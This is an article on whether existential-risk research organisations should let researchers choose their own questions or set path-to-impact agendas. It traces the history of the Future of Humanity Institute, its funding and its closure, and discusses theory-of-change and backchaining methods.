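# Research freedom and focused agendas in existential-risk research

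## What open mandates and path-to-impact agendas are

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's long-term potential. Existential-risk research is the study of such risks and of ways to lower them. Its subjects include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Organisations that do this work must decide how to choose research questions. Some hire able people and let them choose their own. Others first write an agenda that explains how each project should lower the risk, and then hire people to carry it out. Many do some of both.

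Speculation about human extinction from natural causes goes back to the late nineteenth century, as Beard and Torres relate in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, but the field itself is young. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave it its central term in *Existential Risks*, where he defined the idea and remarked on how little systematic work anyone had done. He suspected that this was partly because the gravest dangers come from technologies that do not exist yet, and partly because people dislike thinking about the subject. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched a bibliographic database for documents that use the term "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". They found about ten from 2010 and more than 150 from 2023, though some mention the subject only in passing. A small group of authors wrote many of them.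 In a field this small, what a few dozen people decide to work on largely determines what gets studied.

### Why the choice of question is hard

In most sciences, researchers eventually learn that they chose a bad question, because the drug has no effect or the bridge design fails in the wind tunnel. Existential-risk researchers get much less of this feedback. Bostrom pointed out that nobody can approach these risks by trial and error, since the first error may leave no chance to try again.

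In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, the philosopher of science Adrian Currie sets out the difficulty in more detail. He starts with the lack of precedent for new technologies. Asteroids and volcanoes, by contrast, leave traces in the rock, and our species has survived about a hundred thousand years of them, which is some reason to expect it to survive the next hundred. The systems involved also interact, so researchers cannot study the parts separately. For example, an extreme solar flare would knock out satellites, and the damage would then spread through trade, transport, health and politics in ways that depend on one another. Worse, nobody has a complete list of the dangers, so researchers are unsure which questions will prove fruitful as well as what the answers are.

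Feedback is slow even where researchers already have something to study. The best-documented case is research on AI alignment, which tries to keep the objectives and behaviour of highly capable AI systems compatible with human values. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, notes that researchers cannot ethically "test to failure" when the failure could be civilisation-wide, so they work from sparse and indirect evidence. In a pilot, Navaie also coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person cannot establish a rate, but they suggest that such checks are uncommon. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the alignment literature could be mostly correct or mostly incorrect at any time, and that its readers might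 be unable to tell which. It draws a comparison with nineteenth-century physics, in which a light-carrying aether was widely accepted without good evidence.

Many of the field's topics also began without an agreed method, and some still lack one. The usual word for this is *pre-paradigmatic*, from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who called the shared assumptions of a mature science its paradigm. A pre-paradigmatic field has no agreed problems, methods or standards of success. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* applies the word to AI safety because no description of the alignment problem is universally accepted. *Pre-paradigmatic*, by the research group Dovetail, accepts that researchers have no common concepts or theories, but argues that they broadly agree on the cluster of problems for which they want a paradigm. Disagreement also persists in more applied work.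 *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), an analysis of alignment papers in language processing, found that they often lack a shared basis for comparing studies.

The same is true outside AI. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, Sundaram and Mani (2025) report that several definitions of existential risk are in use and none has become standard. They also find it hard to identify an overall method because people now come to the subject from so many disciplines. Typical tools are horizon-scanning, structured questioning of experts and building scenarios.

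None of this determines which policy an organisation should adopt. People who are struck by how little anyone can foresee will want many people trying different things, while those more struck by how rarely mistakes are corrected will want the reasoning worked out and written down before the work begins.

### The terms

An *open mandate* lets researchers choose their own questions within a very broad mission. The Future of Humanity Institute, which opened at Oxford in 2005 and has since closed, largely worked this way. A *path-to-impact agenda* is a set of research questions chosen because a stated chain of steps leads from the answers to lower risk.

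The chain is a piece of a *theory of change*, an explicit account of how an organisation's work is supposed to produce its intended effect. The term comes from charity and public-sector planning, where people start from a long-term goal and work backwards to what must happen first. MichaelA (2020), in *Do research organisations make theory of change diagrams?*, a discussion on a forum of the effective altruism movement, could find only two research organisations that had published such a diagram. He listed what it might settle for them:

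- which questions to pursue;
- whom the results must reach;
- what to do besides research, such as getting to know the officials who would have to read it;
- how to tell whether the work is on course, when nobody can measure its effect on the long-run future directly.

One of the two was the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to measure well-being. Its director said in the same discussion that, after drawing the diagram, the staff surveyed the people they hoped to influence about what new information would make them more likely to use measures of well-being. They then based the year's research agenda on the replies.

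An open mandate is compatible with a theory of change, meaning an account of how the work has its effect. A director may believe, for example, that gifted people with time and good company will occasionally produce a very important idea. A path-to-impact agenda differs in requiring such an account for each project.

*Research taste* is the ability to judge, before the results are in, which questions and approaches will prove worthwhile. Much of the case for leaving researchers alone rests on it. In the discussion that MichaelA began, Lukas Gloor, drawing on his time at a small research organisation in a young field, doubted that path-to-impact documents help when an organisation has hired people for their ability to prioritise. He thought good researchers weigh the path to impact in every decision, and that writing it down is tedious and oversimplifies it. He granted that this approach gets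 harder to sustain as an organisation grows. Currie describes a similar quality, ingenuity, saying that some people have well-trained expectations about which tricks might work in outlandish situations, which make their search creative rather than chaotic. But scientists usually pick up their sense of a good question from their discipline, along with its blind spots, and a pre-paradigmatic field has few settled successes to learn from.

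A *neglected idea* is a question or approach that receives little work relative to its likely importance, so a small literature alone does not show neglect. Jehn and colleagues found little on asteroids and comets in the literature they mapped, but think this is probably because research has shown an impact to be quite unlikely any time soon. They found the scarcity of work on ecosystem collapse more striking, given its possible scale, but cautioned that ecologists who never use the phrase "existential risk" may already be doing that work. Much writing on AI risk also appears on forums and blogs that their database does not cover. A topic that looks neglected from inside the field may therefore be getting plenty of attention elsewhere.

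### The parts of research freedom

Research freedom includes at least five choices: topic, method, output, timetable and collaborators. An organisation can fix any one of these and leave the rest to the researcher.

In *Setting Research Agendas*, the mathematician Jean-Pierre Bourguignon (2025), a former president of the European Research Council, divides the making of an agenda into six steps: setting objectives, finding support, finding people, fixing a timeframe with moments for revision, choosing when to launch, and carrying out the project and using its results. Different people may make the decisions at different steps. For example, a funder may name the problem and let the laboratory choose the method. An institute may leave the topic open but require a journal article within eighteen months, which in effect rules out any topic that needs three years.

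Output is what managers most often want to steer. In Gloor's experience, researchers often know in theory where their work should appear, but still need a lot of nudging to choose any format other than the one they find most rewarding. He would not push them very hard, for fear of damaging their motivation. An organisation that took his advice would expect its researchers to discuss the audience for their work, then let them decide.

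### An older dispute

Science policy had a similar debate, over bottom-up and top-down funding, before existential-risk research existed. Bourguignon defines bottom-up funding as letting scientists propose projects and define their content, and top-down funding as considering only projects that address the funder's priorities. His model of bottom-up funding is the European Research Council, which he once led, where panels of scientists judge proposals solely on quality and originality. His former role means he is hardly neutral, but he accepts that governments have legitimate reasons to set priorities. Galef (2017), in *Can we intentionally improve the world?*, made the same distinction between "Planners", who pick an important problem and work out how to reduce it, and "Hayekians", named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who expect more from many people following their own interests.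 Planners can point to the Rockefeller Foundation's wheat programme in Mexico, where Norman Borlaug bred a strain that Galef credits with saving over a billion people from starvation. Hayekians reply that most plans to improve the world have failed, and that funding only what can be justified in advance excludes most possible projects. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, fits neither category, because the company wanted valuable innovations but let researchers choose their projects and did not press them for short-term results. Open mandates and path-to-impact agendas do not correspond exactly to bottom-up and top-down funding. Applicants to the European Research Council must still defend a project before getting the money, which an open mandate might not require. A path-to-impact agenda must set out a chain of steps, whereas a ministry can set a priority without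 one.

### One researcher, two employers

An invented example illustrates the difference. Marta is a virologist who worries about engineered pandemics because of an episode that Bostrom recounts. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for pest mice accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and the work soon appeared in the open literature.

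Her first employer has an open mandate. It gives her a three-year contract and a one-sentence mission. In the first year it asks her to attend the weekly seminar, comment on colleagues' drafts, talk to the director now and then about what is on her mind, and have a defensible question by December. It does not ask who will use the answer. She spends the spring on mousepox and the summer on how nuclear physicists argued about keeping their results secret. By the autumn she is writing a paper on when a discovery in any field is too dangerous to publish, and it barely mentions viruses. She has also abandoned two other drafts without anyone objecting.

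Marta's second employer has an agenda based on a chain of steps. Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' orders. The screening misses some dangerous orders. A better standard would catch more of them, if regulators adopted it. Fewer people could then build a pandemic agent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall. Marta works on the third link, drafting the better standard and trying to interest regulators in it. The employer wants a review of current screening by March, interviews with a dozen companies by June, a draft standard by September, and, by the end of the year, two meetings with officials who could adopt it. In December, the employer reviews whether any company has changed its practice and whether the chain still looks sound. If Marta becomes absorbed in scientific secrecy in May, she has to show which link that work would strengthen or replace, or pursue it in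 the evenings.

By December the second employer has a fair idea of whether Marta did what it hired her to do. The first has a paper that may matter well beyond biology or not at all. But if the fourth link is weak, because anyone able to build such an agent could also make the DNA at home, the second employer has paid for a year of competent work that has little effect on the risk. Its milestones would not have revealed this, and neither employer can wait for a pandemic to learn which of them was right.

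### Three positions and four questions

Defenders of the open mandate would hire researchers very carefully and then let them choose their own questions. Defenders of the path-to-impact agenda would start a project only after stating, step by step, how its answers would lead to lower risk. Defenders of *freedom within a fixed mission* would set the goal, let researchers choose their projects, and rely on reviews or mentors to limit drift from it. The Research Scholars Programme at the Future of Humanity Institute is an example of this third arrangement.

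They disagree over four questions:

- Does freedom of direction attract better researchers than an organisation with a set agenda could hire?
- Do people who choose their own questions find more neglected ideas, or do they mostly follow their curiosity and one another?
- Can an employer recognise good research taste when selecting people, given how late the results arrive?
- How should the choice of policy change as a field matures and as the time left to reduce the risk runs down?

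## The case for an open mandate: the Future of Humanity Institute

No organisation in the field practised the open mandate for longer than the Future of Humanity Institute. Nick Bostrom founded it at the University of Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding, and it ran for nearly nineteen years. At its largest it had about 40 staff from philosophy, mathematics, computer science, economics and several other disciplines.

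Anders Sandberg (2024), one of Bostrom's first hires, recounts the institute's history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* and warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. For *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, the journalist Tom Ough (2025) interviewed critics as well as admirers. But Oxford answered his detailed questions only by repeating its short public statement, and the chair of the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, declined to comment. As a result, far more is on record from the institute's side than from the university's.

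### How the institute worked

In the institute's first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom wrote that it pursued "an opportunistic research agenda". He meant that staff would work on questions they could analyse and where new insight would most improve humanity's ability to navigate its future. By 2016 the institute's website had added a third condition, that the question be unduly neglected. Researchers therefore had to consider importance when choosing a topic, but they did not work from a list of approved questions. Sandberg recalls that members began discussing how to set priorities early on and kept returning to the subject. They accepted that they should leave many worthy topics to other people, or for later.

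The institute's research changed as its members changed their minds about what mattered. In the early years they wrote mostly about the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory. Academic and public interest in enhancement was still strong in 2010, but by then members had come to think it would matter far less in the coming years than catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence, and most of them moved on. Sandberg continued to work on the ethics of neuroscience. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in general, but its chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book, *Superintelligence* (2014). If the institute had promised a funder a survey of all the risks, it might have told him to cut the chapter.

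Bostrom protected his researchers from most academic duties other than research. Ough reports that they had no teaching duties and that the pressure to publish in the usual academic forms fell over the years. Bostrom compared his staff to jewels and wanted to build a setting around each that would let them work "with the smallest possible number of distractions". The institute held very few planning meetings, and most meetings were for discussing ideas or presenting research, often informally. Administrators dealt with the university so that researchers did not have to. But researchers had little job security, since their contracts ran for only two or three years.

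The institute did face some questions about impact. Its first funder was the Oxford Martin School, a group of interdisciplinary institutes that the technology entrepreneur James Martin funded. Sandberg says that Ian Goldin, the School's director, pressed every institute to explain how its research could change the world, and that the School helped pay for outreach to policymakers when an institute had a good answer. This was a mild form of the demand that a path-to-impact agenda makes, but it applied to the institute as a whole rather than to each project.

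### What the money allowed

In practice, this freedom depended on who funded the work. In its first years the institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and one of their main sources of money was a European Union project on enhancement that required agreed outputs. They produced these and tried to protect some time for the questions they cared about. To keep their funding, they also had to write papers that other academics would recognise, sometimes on less relevant topics. Outsiders on the appointment panels limited whom the institute could hire. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and chapters, and Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have been written more for the grants than for the mission.

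Some observers took the spread of topics as a sign that the institute lacked focus. A member replied in an online discussion that a lack of unrestricted money forced the staff to chase academic grants and do the work that came with them. The member was addressing possible donors and had a reason to say so. Still, the explanation fits the record. At this stage, the researchers' work was scattered partly because they were not free to choose it, whereas the usual complaint about open mandates is that too much freedom scatters research.

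The main sums that Sandberg reports show how the terms changed:

| Funder | Period | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School | 2006–2012 | £1.3m | Founding grant and extensions |
| Martin School, technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2m | Long-range technological change and its effects on society |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9m | Systemic risk in insurance |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £0.76m | Donations |
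| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m | Unrestricted support |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3m | Unrestricted support |

In the Amlin project, the staff worked on a question set by a funder, which supplied about a fifth of the institute's funding up to 2016. Insurers rely on the same few mathematical models of catastrophes, and Amlin wanted to know whether a shared error in those models could bring down many insurers at once, much as shared mistakes had brought down banks in 2007 and 2008. The researchers produced a scoring system for this kind of risk in 2015. Sandberg calls the work useful but not a natural fit, and the institute later passed it to another Oxford group.

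Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives heavily to work on catastrophic risk, then became the most important funder. Its 2018 grant of £13.3 million was at the time the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, and about three times the total that the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given the institute by 2016. Staff could now set up their own subgroups, with wide autonomy. One group worked on biological risks and another on population ethics, while a programme on the governance of AI grew into the largest team. But the institute left a large part of the grant unspent. The faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring, and it later stopped the institute from hiring at all.

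Sandberg concludes from this history that long-term funding, and funding with fewer restrictions on topic, is worth more than big funding. He reasons that the institute did its best work by taking up subjects before they were fashionable and staying with them for the many years it took other people to join in. A large grant does not allow that if it is tied to a named topic or runs out in two years.

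The part of this lesson about restrictions has good support, since the same small group did work it thought less relevant when grants required it and dropped such work when it could. The part about duration is harder to test. The Martin School's £2.5 million over nine years supports it, because that money kept the institute open when hardly anyone else would fund the subject. But the largest sums were not a fair test, because they came late, much of the money sat in an account, and relations with the faculty were already poor by then.

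### Why ordinary science may be too cautious

Sandberg says that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear place in one discipline, and that in 2005 the institute could offer none of these. Currie, who worked at its sister institute in Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues on general grounds that these preferences are especially harmful in existential-risk research.

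Currie first distinguishes two ways of searching the landscape of possible approaches to a problem. In a cold search, people start near the approaches they already think promising and work outwards methodically, while in a hot search they jump to distant ones. Distance depends on what the searcher expected beforehand. For example, someone asked to continue the series 1, 3, 5, 7 will usually say 9, though 11 fits equally well if the rule is 1 followed by the odd primes. A person searching hot is more willing to try 11. Currie defines a researcher's creativity as how likely they are to try such distant solutions.

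Neither approach is always better. Currie uses a model in which a gambler chooses between two levers without knowing which pays more. Settling early on the lever that has paid more so far wastes few pulls, but the gambler may be stuck with the worse lever for good. Continuing to try both wastes more pulls but makes that mistake less likely.

Currie then argues that the institutions of modern science push people towards cold searches. He takes the historical part from the philosopher Kyle Stanford and adds to it:

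- Once science became a profession, a scientist's livelihood depended on the approval of other scientists, so agreement about which questions are interesting became self-reinforcing.
- After the Second World War, governments moved to competitive grants that fellow scientists review. Applicants must state their goals and likely results in advance, which is hard to do for exploratory work.
- Large laboratories made failure more expensive. A leader who gambles on a strange idea also gambles with the careers of everyone in the lab, and junior staff cannot choose their own direction for years.
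- The job market punishes bad bets. *Nature* found that three quarters of the early-career scientists it surveyed wanted to stay in science, while only three or four in every hundred British doctoral students will get a permanent university post.
- Even an open-minded look at a disreputable idea can damage a scientist's name, and work between disciplines tends to appear in journals that count for less.

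For many subjects this caution does no harm. If researchers already know roughly where the answers lie, they do best to work methodically nearby. Existential risk has so few precedents that nobody knows where the answers lie, and research far from existing work may be no riskier than research close to it. Currie concludes that the incentives of science reward a kind of search that does not suit this problem.

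The Future of Humanity Institute removed many of the pressures on this list. It gave little weight to credentials, disciplinary boundaries or mainstream acceptance, and it tolerated eccentrics. For someone who accepts Currie's diagnosis, the institute was close to the remedy.

The argument is weaker as support for open mandates in particular. Currie calls his list of pressures speculative and does not say which of them anyone should change. He also says a community can be creative even when its members are not. Methodical people who start from widely separated places will cover a lot of ground between them. Ten organisations with different narrow agendas might therefore search more widely than one institute of free researchers who share a building. Currie's target is also ordinary academic science, and a path-to-impact organisation can ignore journals, disciplines and reputations just as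 an open-mandate one can. But it does, like the grant system, require people to say in advance what a project should achieve, and Currie's argument counts directly against that requirement.

He adds that bold searches do not help a community if the results get lost, and the institute had some trouble with this. In 2019 its staff listed threats to the institute and voted on them. Ough learned from a staff member that ten votes went to the concern that too much research stayed in private documents, where it had little wider effect. The top threat received fifteen. Researchers under less pressure to publish can follow an idea for longer, but they also have less reason to write it up for strangers.

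### What research leaves behind besides papers

A second argument comes from Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who joined the institute in 2017 to start its programme on AI governance, which concerns how societies make decisions about AI. Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2020) presents a two-stage model of how research in such a field does good. Research first produces assets, such as technical solutions, a shared understanding of the risks, and competent advisers whom decision-makers trust. Later, those assets help somebody, perhaps a chief executive or a diplomat, to make an important decision well.

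Under what Dafoe calls the product model, the value of research lies mainly in written answers to specific questions. Vaccine research fits this model well because everyone knows what the product should be. Under the field-building model, most of the value lies in the research's effects on the people and institutions involved. Researchers become more competent, experts from other subjects join, thoughtful people gain authority, and junior staff get training and find jobs. Dafoe estimates that "perhaps ~80%" of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the research product.

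Dafoe's main illustration is the attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control after the Second World War. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others to see some of the dangers early. But nobody could have written a usable plan in 1913. The outcome in 1945 and 1946 depended on details of the bomb's construction, Soviet and American bargaining over Eastern Europe, espionage, and the characters of a few officials. The most serious proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed technically brilliant people on hand at the right moment. Dafoe expects the same of AI. He thinks any blueprint written many years ahead is almost certain to fail, but that people who have tried to write one will be much better prepared when the moment comes.

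If he is right, a manager who judges each project by who will use the paper counts only about a fifth of its value. A researcher who spends a year on a question with no obvious user may still become the person a government needs five years later. This is probably the best answer to the complaint that an open mandate produces papers nobody asked for.

Dafoe's estimate is a judgement, though, and he gives no way to check it. He was also running a programme meant partly to build a field. For technical AI safety, he puts the research product's share higher, but still below half, and he thinks the product model fits better as problems become clearer and more urgent. He also says that aiming for good research products may still be the best way to get everything else. He compares this with government fellowships, which go to the best proposals even though officials justify the spending by its wider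 benefits.

His argument also does not settle who should choose the research question. People can gain skill, contacts and standing while working through somebody else's list of questions, and Dafoe's own programme published a research agenda. One can even describe field-building as a chain of steps: train experts, help them earn officials' trust, and have them in place when a decision comes. A defender of path-to-impact agendas could accept the whole essay and ask only that researchers write that chain down. Dafoe's essay does rule out a narrow version of the agenda policy, in which each project must lead to a document that a named person will use.

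### Strains inside the institute

Sandberg admits several failures, and the most relevant here is that the institute kept its early informality for too long. Four researchers can settle a problem over lunch, but when there are forty, somebody has to decide who controls a budget and who may promise what to the university. He thinks a growing organisation must gradually replace informal arrangements with some structure, without overloading people with administration, and that the institute "somewhat failed" to do this.

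In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who had led the institute's programme for young scholars, resigned. He addressed his resignation letter to Bostrom, shared it with staff and some allies, and later showed it to Ough. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership. But he wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, was reluctant to put effort into communicating with his staff, and harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter then reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought it well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and said that it set the institute back administratively by about a year. Cotton-Barratt told Ough in 2024 that the world had "lost somewhere special", and that he had hoped the letter would help the institute improve.

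Other details support the complaint. Bostrom worked at night and disliked interruption. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations posts and sometimes worked as his assistant, told Ough that she knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years. Bostrom protected his own freedom to think as carefully as his researchers', but he was also responsible for running the institute.

Carla Cremer, a former scholar at the institute, went further and told Ough that a good part of its research was of low quality and "maybe even harmful" for understanding global risk. In her view, the researchers were wrong to study dangers such as AI and pandemics separately, and should have studied the institutions and incentives that produce all of them. She also called Bostrom's leadership autocratic and said he overrode signs of trouble. According to Ough, people on the institute's side usually reply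 that studying those deeper causes is valid but unlikely to bring quick results, especially for a small organisation.

A director can let researchers choose their own topics and still be autocratic, if every decision about the institute itself has to wait for him and he would rather be doing research. An open mandate does not require this arrangement. Senior staff at one point discussed keeping Bostrom as head of research and bringing in a chief executive to manage the institute, which would have left the mandate unchanged, but they never carried out the plan.

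### The conflict with the Faculty of Philosophy

According to the institute, Oxford slowly suffocated it. Staff joked about a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. It took that many to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Sandberg adds that the institute found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty, or anyone without a conventional academic career.

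Jan Kulveit, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, gave Ough a more serious example. He had led a project that forecast the first wave of COVID-19, and he wanted to extend it to the whole world to warn of a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit wanted to hire outside software engineers, and the extension never happened.

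In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Every former staff member who spoke to Ough for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an article in *Asterisk*, believed that such measures were meant to stifle their work. *Asterisk* discloses that it receives money from Open Philanthropy. Negotiations occasionally eased the freeze, but by June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

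The case for the university comes largely from people who knew the institute well. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences were small ones, such as using the wrong email service and travelling without risk assessments. Staff once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, and the faculty kept paying the bill. The institute had also outgrown its host and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers, which would have been awkward for any faculty office. Staff told Ough that the university reacted badly when the institute asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Sandberg accepts part of the blame, writing that the institute invested too little in university politics and that its members several times misjudged how the rest of Oxford would receive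 their messages.

Officially, the university said only that it had decided to close the institute after one of its regular reviews of research structures, and that it recognised the institute's contribution. Bostrom told Ough that the reason Oxford gave him was a lack of operational capacity to manage it. The institute's final years also included a scandal unrelated to research policy. In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a racist email he had written in 1996, because a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him, investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. He says he asked whether the email had influenced the closure and the university told him it had not. Oxford has not contradicted him. Toby Ord, one of the senior researchers, said at the farewell gathering that the closure had been "over-determined", meaning that several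 causes would each have been enough.

### How much of this was due to freedom

The freedom itself fairly clearly contributed by leaving the institute with few supporters in the faculty when it needed them. Niel Bowerman, once the institute's assistant director, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom eased the pressure to publish, which gave his researchers time for such ideas but left them without the evidence philosophers normally use to judge one another's work. One Oxford academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers did not think much of the institute.

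The host university caused the slow hiring, rigid pay scales and months of delay over grants, which would have hampered an institute with a detailed path-to-impact agenda just as much. The institute itself neglected management and its relations with the faculty, but that resulted from how Bostrom ran it and had little to do with letting researchers choose their questions.

The Global Priorities Institute, another young centre for large questions, sat in the same faculty and outlived the Future of Humanity Institute. Ough describes it as less zany and more academically legible, which suggests the faculty could accept ambitious subjects if the work took a familiar form. The AI governance team left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and, according to Sandberg, has had great success as an independent organisation. These comparisons are weak evidence, because each is a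 single case and both groups also differed from the institute in subject and leadership.

The astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, thinks the difficulty extends to British universities generally. He argues that audits of research output have made them worse places for long, demanding projects, because universities appoint whoever will score best in the next national assessment and young academics learn to avoid risky research. He suggests that standalone laboratories may now be preferable, though they separate researchers from students. The Future of Humanity Institute did little teaching, so it would have lost less than most by leaving Oxford.

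Senior staff discussed leaving Oxford, joining one of its colleges or moving to the physics faculty. They were reluctant to leave the university because their association with it had helped make a strange subject respectable. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom credited the university's "magisterial inefficiency" with providing "spaces and hiding places" where fragile things could grow. He later told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

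## The case for a stated path to impact

The Future of Humanity Institute did not usually ask its researchers who would use their answers. Defenders of path-to-impact agendas think an organisation should ask this before a project starts, because an accurate, clearly written study can still change nothing. *Building a Theory of Change for Your Research*, a set of workshop slides, lists several reasons. The topic may matter little, or it may be important but nobody has a decision to make about it. If there is a decision, the people making it may find the study hard to use or never see it.

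### Working backwards from a decision

The slides recommend planning a project in reverse, or *backchaining*. The researcher first names the outcome she wants, then the people who could bring it about, then what those people are unsure of, and finally the study that would settle that question.

In the slides' example, a researcher living in France might decide to study French disarmament movements because nuclear weapons pose an existential risk and France has some. But the French arsenal is not a main source of that risk. She might instead ask how valuable it would be to abolish nuclear weapons worldwide. That goal is probably out of reach, and she has not checked whether her work could change the mind of anyone with the power to pursue it.

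In the better version she starts by asking who makes decisions about nuclear risk and would be willing to talk to her. She finds some funders, people in policy and other researchers, and asks them which risks, decisions and uncertainties they think matter most. They tell her that they do not know how best to prevent a huge increase in nuclear arsenals, so she makes that her question. Her path to impact has six steps:

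1. Her research makes it clearer which actions would best prevent such an increase.
2. She takes the findings to the people who raised the question.
3. They fund or carry out advocacy, diplomacy or further research with that aim.
4. A huge increase in arsenals becomes less likely.
5. An extremely large nuclear war becomes less likely.
6. Existential risk falls.

She reasoned from the sixth step back to the first, though the work will proceed in the opposite order. She also used the chain to settle smaller matters, deciding to put the implications for funders at the front of the report, publish it where they will see it and send them copies.

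Any of the five links between these steps can break. If each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold only about 17 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent each, that falls to about 3 per cent. These estimates are crude, since a link can hold in part and a study can do good in ways nobody planned. Even a small chance of preventing a nuclear war may be worth a year's work. But a researcher who estimates each link separately can still find out which one is most likely to break.

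An organisation can choose a whole agenda in a similar way. *Are you working on a research agenda?*, a guide based on the practice of the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, recommends spending at least a tenth of the organisation's time on this. Staff first list everyone whose decisions the research might inform. They weight each person or body by the resources at stake and the chance that the research will have an effect. They then ask these people to suggest questions before sharing the staff's own, and have them rate every question on the combined list.

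Suppose a foundation has £30 million to spend and a 10 per cent chance of acting on the research, while a government office has £100 million and a 1 per cent chance. The expected sums are £3 million and £1 million, so their ratings get weights of 3 and 1. If the foundation rates one question 4 out of 10 and the office rates it 9, the question scores 3 × 4 + 1 × 9 = 21. A second question, rated 7 by the foundation and 2 by the office, scores 23. The ranking depends heavily on the guess of 1 per cent. At 2 per cent, the first question would win by 30 to 25.

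This method favours research that decision-makers already know they want. One reader of the guide, who had studied evidence-based policy, thought tailoring research to what decision-makers want was generally overrated, because foundational research in particular often has an indirect effect. The objection is serious in a pre-paradigmatic field, where the most useful question may be one no funder has thought to ask.

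### What an organisation gains by writing the chain down

The first benefit of a stated path to impact is that other people can find mistakes in the reasoning. In *Nailing the basics* (2023), Alexander, who works at Charity Entrepreneurship, argues that charities need this more than businesses do, because a charity can survive for years with a bad plan, whereas a business would run out of customers. He also thinks that working backwards protects people from looking only for evidence that favours an activity they have already chosen. He describes a research organisation whose unspoken plan is to review the literature, find useful insights and publish them. One young charity improved on this by drawing a chain from its research, through communication with key organisations, to happier lives. Alexander could then see that the chain still left out some steps, since the organisations would have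 to understand the evidence, value it and change a policy as a result.

Marta's employer with the DNA-screening agenda would have benefited in the same way. Because it had written its chain down, a visiting biologist could have pointed out in January that people might make the DNA at home.

A written chain also helps colleagues to coordinate. Michael Plant, director of the Happier Lives Institute, called making one "quite a painful process" because the staff had to state their assumptions and argue about them. He thought that without it their plan would have been less thoughtful and each of them would have had a different version in mind. A colleague added that the institute could not have planned its communications until everyone agreed on whose behaviour it was trying to change.

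Results are also more likely to build on one another if researchers choose their questions together. In the nuclear example, one person could study which actions would limit arsenals, a second which of those actions governments might accept, and a third how inspectors could verify them. The second and third would each need the previous person's answer. Three people with open mandates might write equally good papers on mousepox, scientific secrecy and population ethics, but have little use for one another's conclusions. However, a shared agenda can lead all three to build on the same mistake.

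A list of open questions, with reasons for each, gives newcomers a place to start. They have had little time to develop research taste, and the list lets them borrow someone else's. The workshop slides suggest, however, that researchers usually do best with a mixture of approaches, often moving over time from explicit paths and applied questions towards speculative and basic ones.

Finally, a stated path lets funders hold an organisation to account. The programme Alexander uses as a model kept immunisation camps in India reliably open and paid parents to bring their children. An evaluator could check whether the camps opened, whether parents were paid and how many children came back for boosters. The nuclear chain is much harder to audit. A funder can find out whether the researcher finished her report and whether anybody acted on it, but not whether a large war became less likely. Funders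 can therefore hold the organisation to account only for the early links, and knowing this may lead it to care more about meetings with officials than about whether its advice is right.

### The exchange of 2020

The researcher Michael Aird, who posted as MichaelA, began the 2020 discussion of theory-of-change diagrams. He thought that drawing one might show staff that work they found fascinating had no clear route to anything they wanted to achieve. He also noted that a diagram takes time, may clarify little, and may lead people to neglect work that seems worthwhile but does not fit. He suggested that an organisation might make one and consult it often, without requiring every project to fit it.

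The best-known reply came from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who then ran the Future of Humanity Institute's programme for young scholars. In a separate discussion, *AMA* (2020), Aird had asked him whether the programme or the institute had an explicit theory of change. Cotton-Barratt agreed that having one helps people align their priorities and notice mistakes, but warned that the written version can easily be "dumber than your real internal sense of it". In that case, people may do better to follow their internal sense, and publishing the written version may mislead others.

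He compared this loosely to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. For example, a director may back a project because it resembles an earlier success, the researcher has unusual insight, and the subject seems ready for progress. When asked for a path to impact, she writes that the project will inform policymakers. A year later, somebody cuts the most original part of the project because no policymaker has asked for it.

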